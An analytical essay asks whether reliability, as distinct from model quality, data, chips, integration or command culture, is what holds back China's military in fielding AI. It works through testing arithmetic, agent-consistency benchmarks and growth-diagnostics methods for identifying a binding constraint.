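# Whether reliability is the binding constraint on a lagging state's military AI fielding

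## What does it mean to say that reliability holds back a military's use of AI?

Armed forces want artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of work. The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), says that China continues to speed up its development of military AI. Citing the report, the trade news site DefenseScoop (2025) listed China's investments in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. Such systems may still be years from fielding, which means regular use by military units. A research project, a purchase or a parade display does not count as fielding. A lagging state is one that trails its main rival in fielded military AI, regardless of how its civilian models compare.

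A state can lag in fielding military AI for many reasons. Its models may be weak, its data poor, or its chips too few. Its new software may not work with its old radios and databases, or its command system may leave little room for advice from a machine. It may also have working systems that its commanders, perhaps with good reason, do not trust. One argument about this distrust is that if untrustworthy systems are the main obstacle, knowing how to test AI and show that it works would speed fielding far more than better-performing models would. The same knowledge would add little if the main obstacle were something else.

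Whether reliability is holding back a rival's military use of AI matters to any leading state deciding what to share. A government that fears AI accidents has a reason to help even a rival make its systems safer, and test methods seem harmless to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likens such help to "seatbelts and brakes", which also let a driver go faster. Whether the help would speed up a rival's military fielding of AI depends on what is slowing it now.

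### Performance, reliability, assurance and trust

People discussing military AI often fail to distinguish between how well a system performs, how reliable it is, what evidence supports it and how much people trust it. A hypothetical reconnaissance drone illustrates the differences. Its software looks for military vehicles in camera images and marks them on a map for a brigade headquarters. In trials, it correctly identifies 95 of every 100 vehicles. That figure is its raw performance, meaning how well it does its task on average under test conditions.

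Reliability is how consistently the drone does the same task under the conditions of real use, including enemy interference. A high average score in trials can hide poor reliability. Suppose the software recognises every vehicle in clear air and none in fog. If fog appeared in 5 of every 100 trial images, it scores 95%. Over a river valley where fog covers 40 of every 100 vehicles, it scores 60%. An enemy who learns that the software mistakes plywood tanks for real ones will put out plywood tanks, so an error that was rare in trials becomes common.

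*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes nearly the same case, in which target-recognition software excels in clear weather but may fail in fog or against camouflage. Browne, who works for the US Air Force, and Bailey, who works at the National Intelligence University, point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A single field demonstration may therefore miss the weak points.

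Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Browne and Bailey call it "justified confidence", which they contrast with blind faith. The imaginary drone has no assurance, because nobody has recorded how often it fails in fog or what share of decoys fools it, so its makers can show the brigade commander only the 95%. The stated use matters too, since a 5% error rate may be tolerable in a drone that suggests where an analyst should look but not in one that guides a weapon. Gathering the evidence is also slow. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, where a physical system might need only a few test conditions.

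Assurance knowledge is the know-how for producing such evidence, including test methods, standards, tools, failure analysis and practical experience. A test record applies to only one drone, but the knowledge of how to produce such a record carries over to the next drone and to other systems, which makes it valuable and possibly risky to share. It lets engineers identify fog as the cause of a drone's problems, but they still need suitable images or a different sensor to fix them.

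Finally, trust is the willingness of a commander or operator to rely on the system, and it may be higher or lower than the drone's reliability warrants. One crew might ignore the drone's correct warnings after a single bad day, while another calls in artillery on a plywood tank that the drone mistook for a real one. Browne and Bailey note that militaries have seen both kinds of error with earlier automation. A crew that trusts too little leaves a useful drone unused, while a crew that trusts too much keeps flying a bad one. An unreliable system can therefore be in wide use, and in an army inclined to over-trust, better testing might even slow fielding.

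### From the laboratory to war

The US military has long graded new technology by Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the actual system has worked in real operations. The drone must pass through research, prototyping, trials, purchase, use by units and use in war, and poor reliability can stop it at each stage in a different way.

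Reliability seldom holds back military AI at the research stage. A laboratory can win its next grant with a good average score on test images, even if none of them contain fog. Problems start with the prototype, when engineers install the software on a real aircraft. The camera shakes, the onboard processor is slow, and software that recognised vehicles in stored photographs begins to miss them. Some projects end at this stage because nobody can get consistent results.

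The military then uses test and evaluation (T&E) to judge whether a system is fit for use. The drone may fail because it cannot cope with fog. It may also be held up because the testers do not know how to examine software that has learned from data, and will not approve it. Or it may pass because they flew it only on clear days. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. They cite a US national commission on AI, which found older T&E methods insufficient for such systems.

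Officials buying the drones need an agreed measure of performance against decoys to write into the contract. Without one, they may buy a handful for experiments, or several thousand because of the 95% figure. Once the drones reach a unit, the crews decide whether to use the recogniser. If they switch it off and use the drone only as a flying camera, the state has bought military AI without fielding it. In war, the enemy looks for ways to fool the software, and a commander may ground the drones after they mark a friendly column as hostile. A hard-pressed commander may also keep flying them, because even a poor drone is better than none.

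Browne and Bailey report that decision-makers worry leaders will not adopt AI that is routinely unreliable. The whole argument about assurance knowledge depends on unreliability deterring adoption in this way. This is plausible, but they state it as an expectation and do not measure how often it happens. A drone program that stalls after its trial may equally have run out of money, or lack a data link to the headquarters that was supposed to use the drone.

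### What makes a constraint binding

A binding constraint is the limit whose easing would raise fielding most. Suppose an army can build 1,000 drones a year, train crews for 400 and clear 50 through testing. It fields only 50, so a second factory would not increase the number fielded. Doubling testing capacity would raise it to 100, and further increases in testing capacity would keep raising it until it reached 400, when the shortage of crews would become the binding constraint.

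Real cases are more complicated than this arithmetic. The limit can differ between systems, since a tool that plans warehouse deliveries needs far less proof of reliability than one that selects targets. What looks like a reliability problem can also be caused by another shortage, as when the drone fails in fog because its makers had no foggy images to train it on. And better models and better assurance overlap, because a stronger model may make fewer errors in fog and so pass its tests sooner. The conditional argument holds as long as such side benefits are small compared with the gain from knowing how to test.

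The binding constraint can also be bureaucratic. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the weakness of the United States is bureaucratic friction, which keeps AI from spreading through its military even when the technology exists. If that is right, better models would do little to speed up American fielding, and better tests would help only where the friction comes from doubts about whether systems work.

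### The PLA and the sense in which China lags

The lagging state in this debate is China, whose armed forces are the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases, which *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mechanization gives the PLA weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization collects digital data from those weapons and connects them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the resulting mass of information, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping, China's leader, urged the PLA in 2017 to move faster towards intelligentization, and the PLA hopes to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. It is less clear what would count as success. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024)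 notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague.

China's lag is easiest to measure in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to an index by the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put the American lead at roughly eight months. Estimates from later in the year fall in about the same range. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the German broadcaster DW wrote of a lag of "just a few months", while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat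 as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could be up to nine months.

The DeepSeek test also shows how much a model's score depends on who tests it. By the company's own results, the model was about as capable as American models some two months old. The testing body, CAISI (2026), used nine benchmarks, two of them with non-public questions, and found the model comparable to one released about eight months earlier. Both sets of results, however, measure raw performance. CAISI's questions covered cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not battlefield tasks such as identifying vehicles in fog.

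A gap in civilian models does not translate directly into a gap in military ones. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys faster, has operational data, connects AI to command systems and is willing to use it. Reliability bears most directly on that willingness, and an army with reliable AI could still lack the operational data.

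There is no index of fielded military AI. Bresnick thinks it is hard to establish where either military stands, let alone compare the two directly. Most of the Chinese defence experts in Bresnick's study, writing between 2020 and 2022, believed that the United States was ahead. That view has persisted. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing says in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) that writers in the open Chinese literature frankly admit that China cannot currently close the overall gap. A Taiwan-based analyst in the same article thinks that China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. Chinese state television has shown one soldier supervising some 200 drones, but a televised test doesn't establish whether ordinary units can do the same.

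Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and judged intelligentization to be at a "relatively early stage". They found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage logistics information, but only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions and of teamwork among several AI-driven machines. Secrecy could explain part of the lack of reported use, since a military has little reason to publicise its best systems. It is therefore reasonable to judge that China lags in fielded AI, but this is less certain than its lag in models and may be wrong for swarms.

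### Three versions of the claim

People who say that reliability holds back the PLA may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that reliability is a problem for the PLA. This is hard to deny, because Chinese experts complain in their own journals that AI is untrustworthy. But Bresnick notes that the US military appears to face some of the same obstacles. A problem that both militaries share does not by itself explain why one trails the other, nor does its existence show how many more systems the PLA would field without it.

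A stronger version holds that reliability is one constraint among several. The others might include data, sensors and communications, or weaknesses that have little to do with AI. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) points to divided command and corruption, and stresses that equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness. If this version is right, assurance knowledge might help the PLA somewhat, or hardly at all, just as extra testers would do little for an army that is short of crews.

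The strongest version of the claim is that reliability is the binding constraint. Only this version supports the conclusion that assurance knowledge would speed Chinese fielding far more than better models would. Complaints about unreliable AI cannot establish it, because they do not show that reliability limits fielding more than other constraints do. The evidence would have to include PLA systems that already have the data, chips, funding and links to headquarters they need, but that units still do not use because nobody can show that they work.

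## How much is assurance knowledge worth under each possible bottleneck?

Better AI models and better testing can both raise the number of systems a military fields. Which one raises it more depends on how the military's limits combine and on how cautious its commanders are. The worked examples use simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers. None of the numbers is an estimate for the PLA, whose actual constraints are a separate question.

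### Strict bottlenecks

Suppose a military could field 400 AI systems a year if the quality of its models were the only limit. Its data would support 300. Its engineers could connect 150 to existing radios, databases and weapons, and its testers could clear 100. If every system needs all four inputs, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, yearly fielding equals the lowest ceiling:

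fielding = min(400, 300, 150, 100) = 100

Doubling the ceiling for models to 800 doesn't increase fielding, because the testers can still clear only 100. Doubling the ceiling for assurance to 200 raises fielding to 150, the limit set by integration, and leaves half of the added testing capacity unused. In this case, assurance knowledge is far more useful for fielding than better models.

The result changes if the engineers can connect only 60 systems a year instead of 150. Fielding is then 60 a year, and doubling either models or assurance doesn't raise it, no matter how short of methods and staff the testers are.

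Even when assurance is the lowest ceiling, the gain from raising it cannot exceed the gap to the next-lowest ceiling. That gap is 50 systems in the first example, but it would be five if the integration ceiling were 105. Proving that assurance is a military's binding constraint therefore doesn't establish whether easing it would add a handful of systems or hundreds.

Comparing doublings also ignores how hard each one is to achieve. Test methods are easy to copy once somebody has worked them out, whereas training enough engineers to double integration may take years. A small gain from assurance could therefore still be the easiest to get.

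### Inputs that multiply

Few organisations run into limits as rigid as these. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a softer rule for work that consists of many tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because a cold launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer gives each worker a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is then

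E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α sets how strongly capital raises output, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone works perfectly. The part that matters here is the bracket, in which the qualities multiply.

In fielding, the q's could be the shares of AI projects that clear each hurdle. Suppose 90% have a good enough model, 80% of those have the data they need, 80% of those pass integration, and 50% of those get through testing. Of 1,000 projects a year, 288 reach the units. Improving the testing rate by 10%, from 50% to 55%, raises that to about 317, and so does improving the model rate by 10%, from 90% to 99%. Because the rates are multiplied, a 10% gain in any of them yields 10% more fielded projects, so a gain in assurance is worth no more than an equal percentage gain at any other hurdle.

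Improving the weakest input still raises output the most. Adding ten percentage points to testing raises output by 20%, while adding ten points to models raises it by 11%. Testing also has more room to improve, since perfect testing would double output and perfect models would add only a ninth. But improving either input raises output, so spending on models is not wasted as it was under the strict rule.

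In Kremer's O-ring production function, higher quality in one task can make up for lower quality in another. Better models can therefore make up for worse testing, as long as the quality of testing does not fall to zero. The common reading that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link overstates the constraint. Within a task, however, quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for one good one. Improving one task is also worth more when people do the others well.

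The comparison depends on how easily one input can replace another. The table combines two of the ceilings from the first example, models at 400 and assurance at 100, in four ways.

| How the two ceilings combine | Fielding now | Models doubled | Assurance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two (no replacement) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Harmonic mean (poor replacement) | 160 | 178 | 267 |
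| Geometric mean (the inputs multiply) | 200 | 283 | 283 |
| Ordinary average (free replacement) | 250 | 450 | 300 |

In the first row, doubling assurance adds 100 systems and doubling models adds none. In the second row, the gain from assurance is six times the gain from models. The gains are equal in the third row, and in the last row the gain from models is four times the gain from assurance. "Far more" is therefore true only when the inputs cannot replace one another, or do so badly. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economic study of why some countries are so much poorer than others, applies the same condition to weak links, which cut output substantially only if the inputs are complements.

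Military AI probably has examples of every row. A weapon that cannot enter service without a certificate belongs in the first row. A headquarters that can download a planning tool and try it out is closer to the last, because users may accept an impressive tool without any formal evidence.

### Assurance as information

Modeling testing as a fixed ceiling is crude, because testing also sorts good systems from bad ones. Suppose a military has 100 designs for an AI system. Half succeed 95% of the time, half succeed 70% of the time, and nobody knows which are which. A design picked at random would succeed 82.5% of the time on average.

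A cautious commander who requires a 90% success rate cannot justify fielding any of the 100 designs untested. If testers can tell the two groups apart, the commander fields the 50 good designs, which succeed 95% of the time. A careless commander who requires only 80% fields all 100 untested, because their average is high enough, then drops the 50 weak ones after testing. The same test results raise fielding from 0 to 50 in one military and cut it from 100 to 50 in the other.

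A commander who accepts a 60% success rate will field every design, and one who insists on 97% will field none, whatever the tests find. Testing increases fielding only if the required rate is between 82.5%, the average for all designs, and 95%, the rate for good ones. It reduces fielding if the required rate is between 70%, the rate for bad designs, and 82.5%. Whether assurance knowledge would speed up a military's fielding therefore depends on its commanders' attitude to risk as well as on its technology.

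A requirement of this kind reflects how bad a failure is. If a success brings one unit of benefit and a failure does c units of harm, fielding a design with success rate p is worthwhile when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Requiring 80% means treating a failure as four times as bad as a success is good, and requiring 90% means treating it as nine times as bad.

With these weights, and counting one use of each fielded design, testing is worth 25 units to each commander. The careless commander goes from 12.5 units with 100 untested designs to 37.5 units with the 50 good ones, and the cautious commander goes from nothing to 25 units. Testing leads the cautious commander to field more AI and the careless commander to field less, so the number of fielded systems can be a misleading guide to how much a military has benefited.

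Testing can help even under the strict bottleneck. Suppose the military that can connect only 60 systems a year installs designs without testing them. About 30 of the 60 will be weak. If it tests first and has at least 120 designs to choose from, it can fill all 60 places with good ones. It still fields 60 systems, but their average success rate rises from 82.5% to 95%. Kremer describes the same logic in Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt, whose labour was scarcest, added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

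Real tests sometimes fail good designs and pass weak ones, and knowing how to avoid these errors is a large part of assurance knowledge. Suppose testers give each design ten trials and pass it only if it succeeds every time. Only 3% of the weak designs pass, but only 60% of the good ones do. If the testers instead run 20 trials and allow up to two failures, 92% of the good designs pass, along with fewer than 4% of the weak ones. A cautious military that switched from the first rule to the second would field about 48 designs instead of about 31, without any change in the designs.

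Failure analysis could add more. If engineers learn from the trials why the weak designs fail, and repair half of them to the standard of the good ones, both commanders field 75 designs. The cautious commander then gains 75 designs, and the careless one loses 25 instead of 50.

### When better models make testing unnecessary

Better models can sometimes substitute for testing. Suppose new models raise the reliability of the good designs from 95% to 97% and of the weak ones from 70% to 85%. The average is now 91%, so the cautious commander who requires 90% fields all 100 designs without finding out which are good. Testing the old designs would have let the commander field only 50.

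| The cautious commander's position | Designs fielded | Average success | Net benefit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models, no testing | 0 | – | 0 |
| Old models, testing | 50 | 95% | 25 |
| Better models, no testing | 100 | 91% | 10 |
| Better models, testing | 50 | 97% | 35 |

Better models lead to more fielded systems than testing does, and introducing tests after those models arrive would halve the number fielded. Testing still yields the greater net benefit, because the 50 designs that succeed only 85% of the time do more harm than good given how heavily this commander weighs failure. Assurance knowledge can therefore improve the quality of the resulting force more than better models do, even if it does less for the pace of fielding.

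Better models can replace testing only if the average meets the commander's requirement, so a commander who wanted 95% would still field nothing untested. The progress also has to reach the weak designs. In the example, the weak half gained 15 points and the good half gained two. If new models had instead raised the good designs to 99% and left the weak ones at 70%, the average would be 84.5% and the cautious commander would still wait for test results.

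The commander also needs some reason to believe the 91%. Estimating the average of a whole pool takes much less work than grading each design in it, but even here a little assurance has to come before fielding.

### How many trials it takes

Sorting 95% designs from 70% designs took 20 trials each. Proving that a single system meets a high standard takes far more. If a system's true success rate is R and its trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. Once that chance drops to 5%, an unbroken run of successes would be surprising for a system no better than R, and testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system is at least that good. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

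n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure rate, so each additional nine of reliability multiplies the work by about ten. This is why Browne and Bailey expect AI systems to need thousands of test cases, at least for functions where a failure can kill.

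Other industries set reliability targets that are too strict to confirm by trials alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming the first would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and confirming the second would take about three billion flight hours. Engineers in those fields therefore have to analyze the design as well as run trials.

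The counts in the table are also optimistic, because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a 99% success rate from 299 to 473. A system whose true success rate is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a system must fail no more than about once in 2,800 attempts. A military that asks for proof of 99% is in effect asking for a system much more reliable than 99%, which is another way better models make assurance easier.

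The assurance ceiling of 100 systems in the first example is roughly what a test range can clear in a year if it runs 30,000 trials and each system needs 299. A second range would double the ceiling. A method that halves the number of trials per system would do the same, so know-how can replace money here. If commanders demanded 99.9% reliability, the same range would clear ten systems a year.

Testers can save the most trials by concentrating on the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose analysis of a reconnaissance drone shows that its recognition software fails only in fog, and that 5% of the vehicles the drone will meet are in fog. To fail no more than 1% of the time overall, the software needs to succeed at least 80% of the time in fog. Testers can show that with 14 successful trials in fog, instead of the 299 they would need under random conditions. The saving assumes that the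 software never fails in clear air and that the share of vehicles in fog stays at 5%. If the drone moves to a valley where that share is 40%, the same 14 trials support an overall success rate of only 92%.

Simulation makes each trial cheap without changing how many are needed. Browne and Bailey list simulated environments, digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a physical system) and automated test software among the tools that make broad testing more feasible than before. A thousand simulated flights are as informative as a thousand real ones only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the real failures. If it renders fog badly, for example, every simulated flight may miss the drone's main weakness. Testers therefore still need real flights to check the simulator, though fewer than they would without it.

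Evidence from an earlier version can also count. If a drone's software passed 200 trials before an update, and those results carry over in full, passing only 99 more would support a claim of 99% reliability. This assumes that the update introduced no new failures, which is a strong assumption for software that learns from data. Browne and Bailey warn that a model's performance may drift, and that a system that was ready when deployed can later become unready. A military that retrains its models every month could use most of its testing capacity to retest systems it has already approved.

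Formal verification can replace trials for some properties. It proves mathematically that software behaves in a certain way for every input in a stated range, for instance that a drone's controller never commands a turn beyond a safe angle. The proof requires an exact description of the property and of the system's surroundings. Engineers can define a safe angle, but they can't exactly define everything that looks like a tank. Browne and Bailey say the techniques are improving for "certain AI behaviors", but most target recognition still has to be tested in trials.

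All of these methods replace trials with assumptions, which an enemy has a strong incentive to break. Much of the skill is knowing which assumptions are safe for a given use. Trial results also depend on the trials being independent. Three hundred video frames from one flight over one village are nearly the same trial repeated, and a test team that counts them as separate trials will be far too confident.

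### Has consistency kept pace with average scores?

Better models can replace testing only if they also improve on the cases where current models perform poorly. Researchers have measured something close to this by giving AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) the same task many times.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed at a given task. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding at any task. Over 20 attempts at each task, the first gets a perfect record on 60% of the tasks and the second on almost none, because 0.6²⁰ is about 0.004%. Testing is also much more useful for the first agent, because it shows which tasks the agent should not be given. Real agents fall between these two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of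 Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the most thorough study of the trend, Rabanser and colleagues found little progress in reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, rewording the instructions and making the software tools fail at random. Average scores rose sharply, but the combined reliability score rose moderately on a simulated customer service desk and barely on open-ended research tasks. Models got better at stating how confident they should be, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Their consistency across repeated runs improved little, and smaller models were often at least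 as consistent as larger ones.

However, the study's consistency score measures consistency separately from success, so it is not quite the measure a commander would want. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, and one that improves from a 10% success rate to 90% gets 0.64 both times, although any user would call it far more reliable. The study also left out deliberate attacks, which matter more in war than in customer service.

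METR's own measure accounts for success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent length for an 80% success rate. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), gives METR's results for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. Both horizons grew more than sevenfold between the two models, so reliability at a given task length has improved quickly, while the ratio between the horizons has stayed about the same.

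Across the six recent models that Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Part of this gap arises because METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, its gap would shrink from about tenfold to about threefold. Equal ratios also may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

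METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, as the trial counts above suggest. An 80% success rate is far below what an air defence crew with seconds to react would need.

Some newer tests suggest that the latest models have become much more consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of all attempts, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on the same task was only 12%. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. On the long software workflows in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed in all five attempts than they did on average, while the small GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower. Consistency looks worse in coding. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tested coding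 agents on varied programming work, agents solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solved all three times.

The measurements give some support to the idea that better models can reduce the need for testing, at least in routine office work and among the best models. The Chinese models in these tests seem less reliable than their raw performance would suggest. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 18%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best result on that stricter measure, at 48%. In *APIFlow-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved the most tasks at least once but ranked in the middle for consistency. If the same pattern holds for military software, which neither test examined, a state that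 depends on Chinese models is further behind in reliability than in raw performance.

Developers could close such a gap through training instead of testing. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts can produce the solution, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that further training can make successful behaviour more frequent, though the size of the gap does not predict how well this will work. Developers would still need repeated trials to tell whether the model has become more consistent, so this approach also requires some assurance knowledge.

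## How could an outsider tell which constraint binds?

Economists face a similar problem when they advise poor countries. The schools, roads, courts and banks may all be bad, and the government can fix only a few of them at a time. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed finding the binding constraint on growth and dealing with it first. They begin by asking whether investment is low because returns are poor, because investors cannot keep the returns, or because finance is expensive. Then they look for the cause of that problem.

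A list of a country's deficiencies doesn't show which one binds, as Brazil and El Salvador illustrate. Both countries carried out major reforms in the 1990s and then grew slowly. Both saved little and had poorly educated workforces. But Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30% in 1998, and its growth rose and fell with its access to foreign money. El Salvador paid some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and when its emigrants sent home far more money, investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings held back Brazil, while a lack of worthwhile investments held back El Salvador.

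*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a practical guide to the approach. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, applies four tests from it. According to MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, a constraint is likely to bind if people pay a high price for the scarce thing, if growth changes when its supply does, if people spend money or take risks to get around the shortage, and if those who depend on it most do worst. An outsider can look for the same signs in military AI, although the PLA publishes much less about itself than a central bank does.

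### The four signs in military AI

One sign of a binding constraint is a high shadow price, which is the extra output that one more unit of the scarce thing would bring. In the strict bottleneck described earlier, clearing one more system through testing would add one fielded system, while a better model would add none. Outsiders cannot observe the shadow price directly. But if reliability binds, a military that understands its problem should spend heavily on test ranges, simulators and test engineers. It should also pay more for a proven system than for a more capable one with no record.

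Visible spending can mislead, however. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, note that subsidies and power cuts can make the price of electricity a meaningless measure of scarcity. Likewise, a military may spend little on testing because it already has plenty of assurance or because it neglects assurance. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reports a criticism by the economists Aghion and Durlauf that the method cannot handle cases where both supply and demand are missing. One such case would be an army that has few skilled testers and whose officers never ask for a convincing test report because they have never seen one.

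If reliability is the binding constraint, better testing should lead to more fielding. Suppose a military adopts its first agreed standard for testing target recognition in drones. Stalled drone projects should then start reaching units, while fielding of systems outside the standard continues as before. The comparison matters because a new standard may arrive together with more money and pressure from senior leaders, either of which could increase fielding by itself.

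If fielding does not jump, that is not conclusive either. The next constraint may limit fielding at nearly the same level, or commanders may now be withdrawing untested systems they had fielded. Another check is whether fielding changes when much stronger models become available. If it hardly does, weak models were probably not the binding constraint, but any of the other candidates still could be.

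Lippolis describes a study of Bangladesh's garment industry that used factories' ownership of generators as a sign of an electricity constraint, since generator power costs significantly more than grid power. In military AI, the equivalent workaround is often a person who checks the machine. A unit that distrusts its recognition software can have an operator confirm every target, or it can use the software only in clear weather. Both measures give up some of the speed or reach the software was supposed to provide.

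Keeping a human in charge is ambiguous evidence, though, because the PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, which might want people to control the use of force even if the software never made a mistake. The pattern of human checks could help distinguish the two motives. If the PLA is worried about errors, operators should mostly check the outputs most likely to be wrong, and check less as the system builds up a good record. A concern for political control should instead keep approval with senior officers whatever the error rate, and junior officers should need that approval as much as machines do.

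An easy workaround can also stop a constraint from binding for a while. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade despite weak institutions and modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think the country had worked around its original constraint, and that growth then made other weaknesses, such as its institutions, matter more. Similarly, an army with plenty of operators could field unreliable drones by assigning one person to each. Reliability might start to bind only when the army wanted one person to supervise fifty drones.

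The last sign is who does best. Hausmann illustrates it with animals in the Sahara, in a passage Hahn quotes in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels, which need little water, make up a large share of the few animals that thrive there, while hippopotamuses, which need a lot, are scarce. This suggests that water is the binding constraint.

If reliability is the binding constraint, an outsider should see the state regularly using AI for tasks where errors do little harm, while AI for tasks where errors could do serious harm remains in trials. The first group includes forecasting demand for spare parts, where a mistake might leave a depot with too many tyres, translation that a linguist can correct, and guiding expendable drones, where a miss wastes one drone. The second group includes missile defence and selecting targets near friendly troops.

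Many uses of AI that tolerate errors also have few other requirements. A military can buy translation software that a company trained on civilian text, and run it without connecting it to a weapon, so it would spread early even if data or integration were the binding constraint. A better comparison holds the other requirements constant. The same recognition software, trained on the same images, might show an analyst where to look or guide a munition. If only the first use spreads, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, but a command that reserves lethal decisions for itself would produce the same pattern as unreliable software. Software that predicts engine faults in fighter aircraft avoids both problems, because engines can supply plenty of sensor readings and the software makes no decisions about using force. Since a missed fault can destroy an aircraft, slow adoption there would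 be better evidence that reliability is the binding constraint.

### What the rival explanations predict

*Diagnostics before Prescription* (Rodrik 2010) recommends working out what signal each possible constraint would produce if it were binding. For example, an inflow of foreign money should set off an investment boom if the economy is short of capital, but raise consumption if investors see nothing worth building. The table applies this approach to military AI.

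| If this binds | The military pays dearly for | Fielding jumps after | Likely workaround | Adoption is fastest where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Testing and proven systems | Test methods improve | Human checks, narrow permitted uses | Errors are cheap |
| Data | Sensors, collection and labelling | Units pool data or get new sensors | Simulated, civilian or foreign data | Data is plentiful |
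| Chips | Advanced processors | Chip supply improves | Smaller models, smuggled or rented chips | Modest hardware is enough |
| Integration | Networks and software engineers | Systems get common interfaces | Stand-alone tools, retyping data by hand | Systems work alone |
| Command culture | Little that money can buy | Leaders delegate more | Informal use by staff, AI drafts for superiors | Authority stays where it is |

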